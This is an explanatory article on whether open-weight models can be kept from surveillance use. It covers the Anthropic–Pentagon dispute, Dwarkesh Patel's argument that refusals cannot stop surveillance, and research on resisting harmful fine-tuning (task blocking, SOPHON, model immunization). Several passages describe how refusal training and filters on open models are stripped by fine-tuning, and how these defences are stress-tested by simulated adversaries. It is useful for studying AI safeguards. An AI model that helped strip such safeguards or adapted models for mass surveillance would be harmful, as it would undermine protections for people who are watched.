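# Whether Open-Weight AI Models Can Be Kept from Analysing Camera Feeds for Surveillance

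## Open-weight models and the analysis of camera feeds

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Many of these models now process images and video as well as text. A shop can use one to detect spills in an aisle, and a government can use the same model to watch its population through street cameras. People who fear such government use disagree about whether anyone can prevent it by training the models differently, by controlling who gets them, or by law.

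In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead anyway. Other reports from this user mentioned AI models that the police ran on their own machines. One listed DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which are Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, a freely available program that detects people, cars and other objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm the list, and nobody knows which model, if any, planned the campaign after ChatGPT refused. The case is also only partly relevant to camera surveillance, because the campaign consisted of social media posts and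 involved no cameras.

A police agency that wants software to analyse footage from its street cameras may be turned down by the company it approaches. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused contractors for US federal law enforcement who wanted to use its models for tasks including surveillance of citizens, according to two unnamed officials cited in Albergotti's *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (2025). Closed-model companies do not all respond the same way. *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (Reason, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a Defense Department agreement, supposedly with the same restrictions, on the day President Trump banned federal agencies from contracting with Anthropic over its limits on domestic mass surveillance. An agency that is refused could still download an open-weight model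 that analyses video and run it on its own computers, where no company can block that use.

### Open and closed models

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces the right outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets people download the weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own machines and sells access, so customers send it requests and receive answers.

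The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places AI models on a scale from those no outsider can use at all to those whose weights, code and training data are all published. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 fall in between, with public weights but private training data. People often call such models "open source", though strictly that term requires more. The best of these models trail the strongest closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

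Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, which adapts a finished model to a particular job, such as writing up medical notes or handling a minority language. Developers use similar methods for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests but usually leaves it able to carry them out. Many developers also add external safeguards, which are separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful.

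Customers cannot access the filters or weights of a model that runs on a company's servers, but they can change both when the model runs on their own machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes disabling a filter that ships alongside an open model as trivial. Users can also fine-tune the weights until the model stops refusing requests or gains an ability that its developer left out. Researchers are still studying how much work this takes and whether developers can make it much harder.

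Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model library Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases. A library can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it or post it elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

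A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts. Much of that ability disappears with an open model. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a group of accounts, probably in China, used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a surveillance tool. The tool would scan social media for, among other things, calls to attend human-rights demonstrations, and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could see this work because it was done in ChatGPT, and it banned the accounts. But the code mostly named a small version of Meta's Llama as the tool's engine, run through a program called Ollama, and OpenAI could not see whether or where the tool ever ran.

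People want open-weight models in large part because they can run them on their own computers. This lets a hospital use a model without sending patient records to anyone, and it lets a police force analyse camera feeds with the same privacy.

### How software analyses a camera feed

A camera feed is a series of still images, and analysing it usually involves four tasks, which a single product may combine. The software detects people, cars or bags, marking where they are in each image and following them from one image to the next. It recognises people by comparing their faces with a gallery of known faces, and vehicles by reading their number plates. Where no face is visible, it may still find the same person on another camera from clothing, build or gait, without attaching a name. It describes what is happening in labels or sentences, such as "a man in a grey coat hands a bag to another man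 beside a van". It also searches, so that an officer can ask a question about weeks of stored footage and get back the matching clips.

Specialised software has long handled detection and recognition without a language model, so keeping language models away from cameras would not remove these capabilities. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*, a study of Chinese procurement notices, cites one from Liaoning province that required equipment to recognise over a hundred makes of car and thousands of models, with 97 percent accuracy by day and 93 percent at night. The same notice mentioned a camera that could track pedestrians and vehicles at once and link faces with bodies and number plates.

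The newer models mainly add the ability to describe and search footage. They are vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. The fullest account of the change is *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), by Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). He explains that older programs could recognise only the objects they had been laboriously trained on. To tell horses from elephants, such a program needed perhaps millions of pictures of each. A vision-language model might find a zebra in a video without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. It is not limited to a fixed list of objects, and it also seems much better at interpreting a scene as a whole.

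Stanley adds two effects that have more to do with who can use the technology. The first is low price. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that describing all 68,000 pictures in a personal photo library with Google's Gemini would cost $1.68, and video seemed to cost roughly 10 cents an hour. Those prices were for a hosted model, but Stanley expected that companies would increasingly be able to run such models locally too. The second is that users can give instructions in everyday language. Some of Stanley's examples are harmless, such as asking for a text message when the dog gets on the couch, but another is "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". With older software, somebody would have had to build that category before a customer could use it, whereas the customer can now just type the request.

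In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier also says the interesting development is that people can ask questions about footage in natural language and get answers. He was commenting on a Financial Times investigation, which also ran in The Irish Times as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). Intelligence officers and security officials interviewed for the investigation said older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while new ones can look for two men handing over a bag, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a car that keeps driving past the same spot. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," a European official said.

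The difference between old and new is a little less sharp than that suggests. Stanley notes that software could already search footage for a man in a purple shirt carrying a violin case. But the person searching had to know that the violin case mattered, whereas someone can search for people behaving like couriers without knowing what any of them looks like.

Schneier's *AI and Spying* (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which reveals where a person went and whom they met, from spying, which also reveals what they said. Computers and networks made it possible to surveil everybody, but spying on everybody also required a machine that could make sense of the material, and Schneier thinks one is nearly available. Video had a similar limit, because cameras have long recorded far more than anyone could watch. According to the investigation, Iran hacked security cameras in Israel but got limited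 use out of them because it could not process the stream of images.

None of this shows that a downloaded model is good enough. The investigation names two firms that sell such systems, Conntour and Airis, but doesn't identify the models they use. Its most striking results came from Israeli intelligence, which combined the video with human sources and much else. Chinese police can buy something similar ready-made. Hikvision's latest cameras let officers find clips by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*.

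The systems also make many mistakes. Testers at the trade publication IPVM, quoted by Stanley, found some of one product's results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". On police body-camera footage, models failed in one case out of four to identify basic details such as whether an officer had drawn a gun, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026). An error rate like that ought to rule out using a model's output as evidence, but it is a smaller obstacle to an agency that wants to cut ten thousand hours of footage down to fifty clips for an officer to check. An agency that tolerates false accusations may skip the check.

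### The shop, the suspect and the population

"Surveillance" covers uses of a camera that have little in common. The ACLU's *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019) begins with a convenience store in the 1980s, where a camera fed a video recorder in a back room. Customers knew it was recording them and mostly went about their business, since nobody was likely to look at the tape unless something dramatic happened. They can rely on that less when a model analyses the feed and alerts the owner, though the camera still covers only one shop.

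A police search for one suspect starts from a person and a reason, and it can have a time limit and a judge's approval. But to find the suspect, the software has to go through footage of everyone who passed the cameras, including people whom nobody suspects, and the same equipment can be used just as easily to search for the next person. American police increasingly use real-time crime centers, whose software pools immense amounts of data and greatly extends what officers can see, as NPR reported in *Flock is catching flak* (2026). In November 2026 an independent audit recommended that Seattle's police get a warrant before using their center to track people, according to *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (2026).

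Mass surveillance usually means watching many people, constantly or in bulk, without suspecting any of them individually, though its legal meaning is disputed. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, Schneier and Penney (2026) point to China, which has more than 600 million cameras. When Lao Duan, who had lost his job and defaulted on loans, visited Beijing, the system recognised his face at an intersection and displayed it on a billboard with his name, his ID number and a notice that he was untrustworthy. Schneier and Penney worry most about people who never appear on a billboard but grow careful because they might. They argue that same-sex relationships and marijuana could become accepted only because some people were able to break the old rules first.

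Opinions split most visibly over the search for a suspect, and company rules already differ on it. Anthropic's usage policy, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, forbade using its models to track a person's physical location without consent. Read literally, that rules out an ordinary manhunt. OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", and Albergotti read "unauthorized" as leaving room for lawful police work. Schneier and Penney would ban facial recognition itself and limit data retention.

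The main views behind these preferences disagree on three questions. The first is whether limits that a developer builds into a model survive once strangers have the weights and can retrain it. The second is whether anyone can separate surveillance from ordinary video analysis, since finding a lost child and finding a dissident take the same detection, matching and typed question. The third is how capable a model the work needs, and at what cost. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is among those who think that restricting models will not stop surveillance. If a model a year behind the best can monitor a street well enough and cheaply enough, the best models' refusal hardly affects the agency in the opening example.

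## The view that restricting models will not stop surveillance

Patel's version of this view came out of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The military began using Claude in 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a contract from the summer of 2025 required the military to follow Anthropic's usage policy like any other customer, but in January 2026 the department asked to use the model for "all lawful purposes" instead. Anthropic would agree only with exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company explained that it considered today's models too unreliable to control weapons and mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Better models could therefore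 remove the objection to weapons but not the one to surveillance.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The podcaster Robert Wiblin points out that the government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries. In an April order reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), three appeals judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the determination.

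Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked the president's ban on the company's products across the government. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." But *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

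On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority's main worry was that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or extract data through it, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by late November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that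 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Patel's argument

Patel responded about a week after the designation in an essay, which he also read aloud on the Dwarkesh Podcast as *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026). Most of it is about whose orders AI systems should follow once they do most of the work in armies, police forces and offices. He uses surveillance as an example, and thinks a government with control over AI could do much worse.

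Open models come into the essay as a reply to other people. Some had blamed the dispute on there being only three leading AI companies, which gives a government a short list of firms to lean on. Patel answers that spreading the technology more widely would make things easier for the government, because it would no longer need those three. He doesn't set out his reasoning as a list, but it goes roughly like this:

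1. Open models reach the level of the best closed models about a year later.
2. Watching camera feeds does not require the best model.
3. A government can therefore pass over the companies that refuse and use an open model or a more willing vendor.
4. No government will call what it does mass surveillance, so a promise not to conduct "mass surveillance" restrains it very little.
5. Once the technical means exist, only the political expectation that a government does not do this stands in the way.

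Tests of models could confirm or refute the claims about the lag and the demands of camera work. They could only partly settle whether an agency can go elsewhere, because that also depends on budgets, staff and computers. The claims about euphemisms and political expectations are political, so someone could accept everything Patel says about models and still think that courts or legislatures restrain governments more than he believes.

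His final version of the argument does not depend on open weights. He says that within 12 months a great many organisations will be able to train a model as good as today's best, and one of them will be willing to sell it for surveillance. If he is right, stopping people from downloading models would not be enough either.

### How well the steps hold up

Patel's figure for the lag is close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. He applies it to a hypothetical case in which the best closed models can support mass surveillance in 2027 and their makers refuse to sell them for it. Open models would then catch up by late 2027 or 2028. He mostly assumes that such a model could handle a camera feed and gives no results from tests on footage, but he does use the price of open models available in early 2026 to estimate what it would cost to watch every camera in America.

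*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post from the week before on the blog Windows on Theory, supplies some of the missing reasoning. It argues that because a government already has a monopoly on violence, it could use AI for political control without any new physical technology or models as clever as a Nobel laureate. For example, the leaders of a tax agency staffed by AI could open investigations into their political enemies on a large scale, and current models could arguably do much of the work already.

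The post also argues that a well-behaved model might carry out an audit without being able to tell that somebody had picked the target for political reasons, which would matter even if every company kept its refusals. A human auditor reads the news, whereas the model has little information beyond the task in front of it. A model is in much the same position when an officer asks it to follow a woman in a green coat from camera to camera. Even if it would refuse political surveillance, it may have no evidence that the task is political.

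The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* also accepts the one-year lag, but treats it as a reason to worry more about open models. North Korea, Iran and Russia may never train a frontier model, but they have armies, hackers and computers, and the post warns of what they could do with open models only a year behind. Some people see this as a reason to restrict open models, though Patel's argument gives them reason to doubt that restrictions would help.

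The Pentagon has now gone elsewhere, though it turned to OpenAI rather than downloading a model. It reached that deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, on terms also available to other AI companies, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic*. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, its chief technology officer said. Patel was therefore right that a government can find another supplier, though it took hours rather than a year. But if OpenAI's deal does keep Anthropic's restrictions, the Pentagon is still bound by them.

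The euphemism claim is harder to test. In February the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. Patel would expect any government to issue such a denial, and he points to the years in which the National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone records. But a department with no such plans would also deny having them, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

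The Pentagon also had an ordinary reason to reject Anthropic's terms. Patel concedes that a military cannot give a contractor the power to shut off technology it relies on. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's Starlink connections during a war that Musk considers unjust. Patel says that in Hegseth's place he, too, would probably have refused to use Anthropic's models, but he objects to the attempt to damage the company's other business.

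The euphemism claim is also a problem for Patel's own remedy. He wants laws and norms against governments using AI for mass surveillance and censorship, but a government that can rename a programme to get round a contract could try to get round a law the same way. Contracts and laws would probably work better if they named particular acts, such as searching everyone's faces without a warrant, instead of using the disputed term "mass surveillance".

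### Whether a company should have a veto

Some critics think Anthropic was wrong to refuse, whatever the refusal achieved. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, called the company's concerns legitimate but its position intolerable. Amodei has compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it.

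Patel replies that AI is more like industrialisation than like a bomb. Free societies banned or regulated particular dangerous products of industry, such as chemical weapons, without letting the government seize any factory it wanted. He adds that half a dozen of Anthropic's competitors could have supplied the Pentagon voluntarily, so it had no need to coerce Anthropic. If only one company could build such systems, he would agree that it should not stay in private hands.

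He thinks the government had no need to coerce Anthropic because there were plenty of other suppliers. He admits that this reply has a drawback, since he thinks those other suppliers are also why Anthropic's refusal cannot stop surveillance.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute also sides with the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Wiblin, who defends Anthropic against charges of hypocrisy, naivety and contempt for democracy, says most people agree that simply ending the contract would have been fine. Patel and Lin also think it would have been fine. Their position protects companies from retaliation, but it does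 not protect people from camera surveillance if the next supplier agrees to allow it.

### What a refusal can still do

Even if every step of Patel's argument is correct, it shows only that refusals cannot prevent surveillance permanently. They might still delay it until open models are good enough for the job. An agency would have to wait about a year if only the newest closed models could do the job and every company that makes one refused, but it would not have to wait at all if open models could already do it. Refusing therefore gives companies some leverage, but only over work that needs a frontier model, and Patel thinks watching cameras does not.

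A refusal can also cause delay and expense. The Pentagon's move away from Claude took about six months and was still unfinished in September, although the department is rich and had rival companies offering to help. A city police force that had to set up an open model would have to pay for the computers and engineers that a hosted service includes in its price. Still, the Pentagon's figures cover all its classified AI work, and they don't show that the refusal delayed any surveillance. Anthropic wrote in February that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the changeover.

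Patel cares most about the effect on norms. He expects another vendor to step in within a year, but he still calls Anthropic's stand valuable and commendable because it helps establish that a free country does not surveil its citizens this way. He compares the norm he wants to the one against using nuclear weapons in war, which took hold after 1945. Such a norm can work while the technology remains available, so it doesn't matter to him that Anthropic cannot keep capable models out of the government's hands.

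Patel also thinks that individual refusals have prevented disasters. East German border guards refused to fire on people crossing to the West in 1989, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov broke protocol by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that he judged to be a false alarm. So he would like AI models to have a robust moral sense of their own.

His argument about open models makes that hope look weaker. East Germany could not replace its border guards overnight, but an agency whose model refuses an order can load a different one. A refusal by a downloaded model is also unlikely to do much to support a norm. Anthropic refused in public and suffered for it, so everyone could see that it had set a limit and was prepared to defend it. But an agency running models on its own computers can switch to a more obedient one without anyone outside learning that the first one refused.

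Whether other companies follow Anthropic will depend partly on how much refusing costs them. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. Lin's ruling would limit such losses to business with the government itself, while the appeals ruling makes them harder to avoid. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic told the court that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

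Patel lists other ways the government can press a company: permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust enforcement, and federal contracts with the large technology firms that supply Anthropic with chips and money. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred vendors from disabling or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that soldiers depend on. Regulation would not help European companies much either. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so a laboratory that refused would have to rely on its contract.

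A norm also needs a public that objects when someone breaks it. An essay in the magazine The Argument suggests that most people dislike surveillance but put up with it because they see no alternative. It cites the former OpenAI researcher Zoe Hitzig, who wrote about people permanently sharing their locations with friends and family, a small step once they have shared them with a corporation. The essay urges readers to reconsider this resignation, because AI can interpret the collected information as well as store it. But if most people are already used to being watched, the expectation Patel is counting on may not be very strong.

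## The view that limits can be built into the weights

Patel assumes that an agency can get an open model to do anything the model is capable of, because nobody can interfere with what happens on the agency's own computers. Some researchers want to publish models for which that is false. Such a model would do most jobs well but one harmful job badly, even after somebody tried to retrain it.

None of this view's proponents expects the limit to be unbreakable. Casper and colleagues want much more work on such limits, but they grant that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the retraining difficult. That could still matter, because a city police force with two engineers might give up, though a national intelligence service might pay whatever the retraining costs.

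The best argument for building limits into the weights is that the alternatives depend on restricting who can get them, and weights leak. Meta gave its first Llama model only to people who applied and accepted its terms, and somebody leaked it anyway. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, concluded from such cases that developers should plan for everyone having access to the weights and make the weights themselves as harmless as they can. Their first example of misuse is an oppressive government that adapts a language model to identify dissidents. Henderson and colleagues also hope to keep open models available, since regulators may restrict access to all of them if people keep adapting them for harm.

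### Task blocking

Henderson and colleagues call their approach task blocking. It aims to make adapting a model to a blocked task require so many resources that an adversary might as well start from scratch. The researchers therefore compare the published model with an untrained one of the same design, whose weights are random, and define success in two ways.

One definition concerns data. Suppose the adversary has a fixed number of examples of the harmful task, tries many ways of fine-tuning and keeps the best result:

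- data advantage = best score starting from the published model − best score starting from the untrained model, with the same examples

They average this over different numbers of examples. An ordinary pretrained model has a large advantage, since learning quickly from a few examples is what makes such models useful. A perfectly blocked model has an advantage of zero or less.

The other definition concerns computing, and it matters when examples are so plentiful that even an untrained model would eventually learn the task. Here the adversary has a target score and wants to reach it cheaply:

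- computing advantage = computing needed to reach the target from the untrained model − computing needed to reach it from the published model

Computing can be measured in arithmetic operations, training steps or hours. The developer again wants a result of zero or less. Under both definitions, the adversary may search for the best method, and the size of the search represents the adversary's budget.

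The training meant to achieve this has two levels. In the inner loop, the developer simulates an adversary by adding a new output layer for the harmful task to the current model and fine-tuning the result for several steps. In the outer loop, the developer measures how well that fine-tuning worked and changes the original weights so that it would have worked less well. The developer must also train the weights on a task it wants to keep, because the easiest way to make the harmful fine-tuning fail is to ruin the whole model. The outer loop therefore minimises the loss, a measure of error, on the wanted task minus the average loss on the harmful task after the simulated fine-tuning. This pushes the wanted task's loss down and the harmful task's loss up.

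The developer strengthens the simulated adversary by training its output layer, and the size of the steps it takes, to be as effective as possible. When a task has only two possible answers, a model can get the highest possible loss by always giving the wrong one, but an adversary could then reverse its answers to get the right ones. Henderson and colleagues also strengthen the simulated adversary by correcting for such flips before they measure the loss, so flipping the answers doesn't raise it.

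They tested the method on professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender, aiming to keep the model's ability to identify profession while blocking its ability to identify gender. At first the test was too easy for the adversary, since even an untrained model could identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy after ten examples. They then replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", which gave a pretrained model an advantage over an untrained one that the method could try to remove. They used BERT-tiny, a miniature version of Google's language model BERT, to save on computing.

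The researchers attacked the model after 50,000 steps of blocking. Each attack tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, and the researchers repeated the whole search six times. At every amount of data tested, the blocked model was nearly as bad at learning gender as an untrained one. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during blocking was enough, although the attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which strips information about gender from a model without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect on the attacks.

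The blocked model also learned to identify professions from fewer examples than the ordinary BERT-tiny did. Henderson and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the blocked model, because they had trained it on professions during the blocking. They did not find out whether people could still fine-tune it for tasks that the developer had never thought of, and being able to do that is a large part of why people want open models.

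The experiment is somewhat relevant to surveillance. Henderson and colleagues mention that a state might want to automatically find people of a certain religion or sexual orientation, and guessing gender from a biography is a mild version of that. But a tiny model that sorts short texts into two groups is very different from a model that searches street footage for whatever an officer types.

To close that gap, a developer would have to define the blocked task and collect examples of it, perhaps clips of people followed from one camera to the next. It would then have to show that a large vision-language model resists relearning the task from a great many examples. Henderson and colleagues measured only the data advantage and left the computing advantage for later work. The computing advantage is probably the one that matters here, because a police force with hundreds of cameras has more footage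 than it can watch, even if somebody must still label some of it.

The comparison with an untrained model also overstates how useful successful blocking would be. An agency faced with a blocked model would download last year's model or one whose developer had blocked nothing, or buy ordinary face-recognition software, rather than train its own model from scratch. Henderson and colleagues make this objection to access controls, which fail if one equally capable model is freely available, and it applies equally to task blocking. Blocking would hinder the agency only if the agency could get no other good model.

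### SOPHON

The next year, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Zhejiang University and Ant Group applied the idea to models that process images. In *SOPHON*, they modify a pretrained model before release, aiming to preserve its performance on its original task while making fine-tuning for a restricted task take at least as much effort as training a model from scratch.

Deng and colleagues' method alternates between two kinds of training. Fine-tuning suppression simulates an adversary who retrains the model for the restricted task, measures the adversary's results after each of 50 rounds and adjusts the original weights to make those results worse. The simulated adversary's settings vary at random to prepare for adversaries who retrain the model in different ways. Normal training reinforcement then trains the model on its original task to restore the performance it lost. A single number sets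 the balance between the two goals.

Suppressing a model's ability to do a restricted task is technically difficult because the usual classification loss gives larger corrections the more wrong the model is. In ordinary training, the corrections shrink as the model improves, but when a developer tries to raise the error, they keep growing and training tends to become unstable. Deng and colleagues replaced this loss with two others whose corrections shrink as the model gets worse at the restricted task.

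The choice between those two losses matters for cameras. One needs labelled images and blocks only the classification that the labels describe. The other needs only the images and pushes the model towards giving every answer equal probability, so it blocks any classification of images of that kind. Deng and colleagues give the example of racial profiling from photographs of faces. A developer could use the labelled version to block the classification of faces by race and leave other uses of the same photographs alone, whereas the unlabelled version would block every classification of faces.

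In their main experiment, they took a model that could sort pictures into ten simple categories and tried to stop anyone from fine-tuning it for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten categories. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes through the fine-tuning data. Random guessing would score 10 percent.

| Starting point | Accuracy on the restricted task |
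|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.7% |
| Original model, retraining all its weights | 84.8–85.1% |
| SOPHON model, three ways of fine-tuning | 10.4–15.2% |

The treated model's accuracy on its original task fell from 99.6 to 96.2 percent. Deng and colleagues repeated the test with other restricted tasks, model designs and fine-tuning methods. The worst result for any model design was 18 percent, still far below what an adversary would get from an untrained model.

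The researchers also treated a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to prevent anyone from adapting it to produce faces. After 20 passes, its error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. But the error had fallen from 0.913 after the first pass and was still falling when the test ended, so an adversary who trained the model for longer might have lowered it further.

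These results are much stronger than anything Henderson and colleagues had, and they come from image models. But the task was easy to define because a classifier has a fixed list of answers. A vision-language model answers whatever the user types, so a question like "where did this woman go next?" has no list of labels to scramble. A developer could block all analysis of people in street scenes, but then the shop could not use the model to count its customers. To be useful against surveillance, the labelled version would have to block one family of questions in every wording and language without affecting others.

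Deng and colleagues at least aim to make the model fail at the restricted task both before and after fine-tuning. This matters because an officer may be able to use a vision-language model for surveillance without retraining it, and blocking adaptation does not remove an ability the model already has at release.

### Attempts since 2024

Since those two experiments, researchers have tried to explain when blocking is possible. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) give a formal definition in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They picture fine-tuning as a walk down into a valley, where height is the error. A walker who always takes the steepest way down soon reaches the bottom of a round valley, but zigzags and makes little progress in a long, narrow one. The condition number, which is the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest, measures how narrow the valley is. A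 number near one means fast learning.

By their definition, a developer has immunised a model if it meets three conditions:

- The condition number for the harmful task is much larger with the model's help than without it.
- The condition number for the wanted task is no larger with the model's help than without it.
- The model still performs about as well on the wanted task.

The researchers tested this on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The harmful tasks were identifying makes of car and, using Country211, identifying the country where a photograph was taken. The second is close to something an investigator might want. With a vision transformer, a common modern design, the treatment worsened the harmful task's condition number relative to that of the wanted task by a factor of about 35 for cars and 41 for countries. Accuracy on ImageNet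 rose slightly, from 81.8 to about 83 percent. With ResNet18, an older design, the effect was much weaker and accuracy fell by three to six points.

Their adversary trained only a new final layer, but anyone with the weights can retrain the whole model. A narrow valley also only slows learning. In the simple linear models for which they have proofs, the information about the harmful task can remain, and an adversary might recover it with a training method that handles narrow valleys better.

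In the linear case, their proof shows that how hard a task is to learn depends on the images, not on the questions asked about them. When the harmful and wanted tasks use images with the same statistical structure, no treatment can make one hard to learn while keeping the other easy. The method works on photographs of cars because they differ enough from the rest of ImageNet, but a search for a lost child and a search for a dissident could use the same footage. The proof does not extend to large models, so it doesn't rule out blocking only one of those searches, but a developer who claimed to have done so would need to explain how.

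All these methods require the developer to know in advance what to block. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, regard that as unrealistic and try to prevent all unauthorised fine-tuning. They choose 70 percent of the weights early in training, train only those and leave the rest at their random starting values. They then publish all the weights but keep the list of trained ones secret. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without the list also changes the untrained weights, which disrupts what the model has learned. The developer can give the list to trusted users.

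The effect was modest. The tests used two small language models and a standard set of exercises, such as telling whether a film review is positive. On that exercise, full fine-tuning raised an ordinary model with about a billion weights from 51 to 83 percent and the protected model from 51 to 76. On another, judging whether a sentence answers a question, the ordinary model reached 79 percent and the protected one 64. An adversary can therefore still teach the protected model quite a lot, though less than an ordinary one, and so can a hospital that has not asked for the list. The method also does not limit abilities that the model already has at release.

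*Patronus* (2025) extends non-fine-tunable learning to text-to-image models, arguing that earlier work had covered only simple classification. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) examines how long the simulated attack should be and finds that longer simulations match the direction of later attacks better than short ones. The 16 simulated steps that were enough for BERT-tiny may therefore not be enough elsewhere. The newest paper, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026), reaches the conclusion in its title for classifiers, image generators and language models.

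None of this work blocked a task in a complete vision-language model. The nearest experiments concern the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the rest of the model uses. In *Probe-Me-Not*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024) changed encoders so that people could not build classifiers for forbidden subjects on top of them. In one test they blocked military uses of a vision transformer from Facebook and kept civilian ones. They also found that a developer who has only a description of what it wants to forbid can use an image generator to produce the example pictures. That would help with surveillance, since the developer would not have to collect footage of real people. But Ding and colleagues assume that the user cannot see or alter the encoder's weights, and anyone who downloads an open model can do both.

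*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) deals with face recognition, which is closer to what the police would want. It examines CLIP and several other widely used encoders whose developers never trained them to recognise faces. The encoders still carry a little information about who is in a picture, most of it in a small part of their output. Removing that part reduced the accuracy of simple face matching nearly to chance and left the encoders useful for other work. *TrustCLIP* (2026) aims to stop people from rebuilding a photograph from CLIP's output. Software could find a face in 70.2 percent of the pictures rebuilt from ordinary CLIP but in only 19.8 percent of those rebuilt from the protected version.

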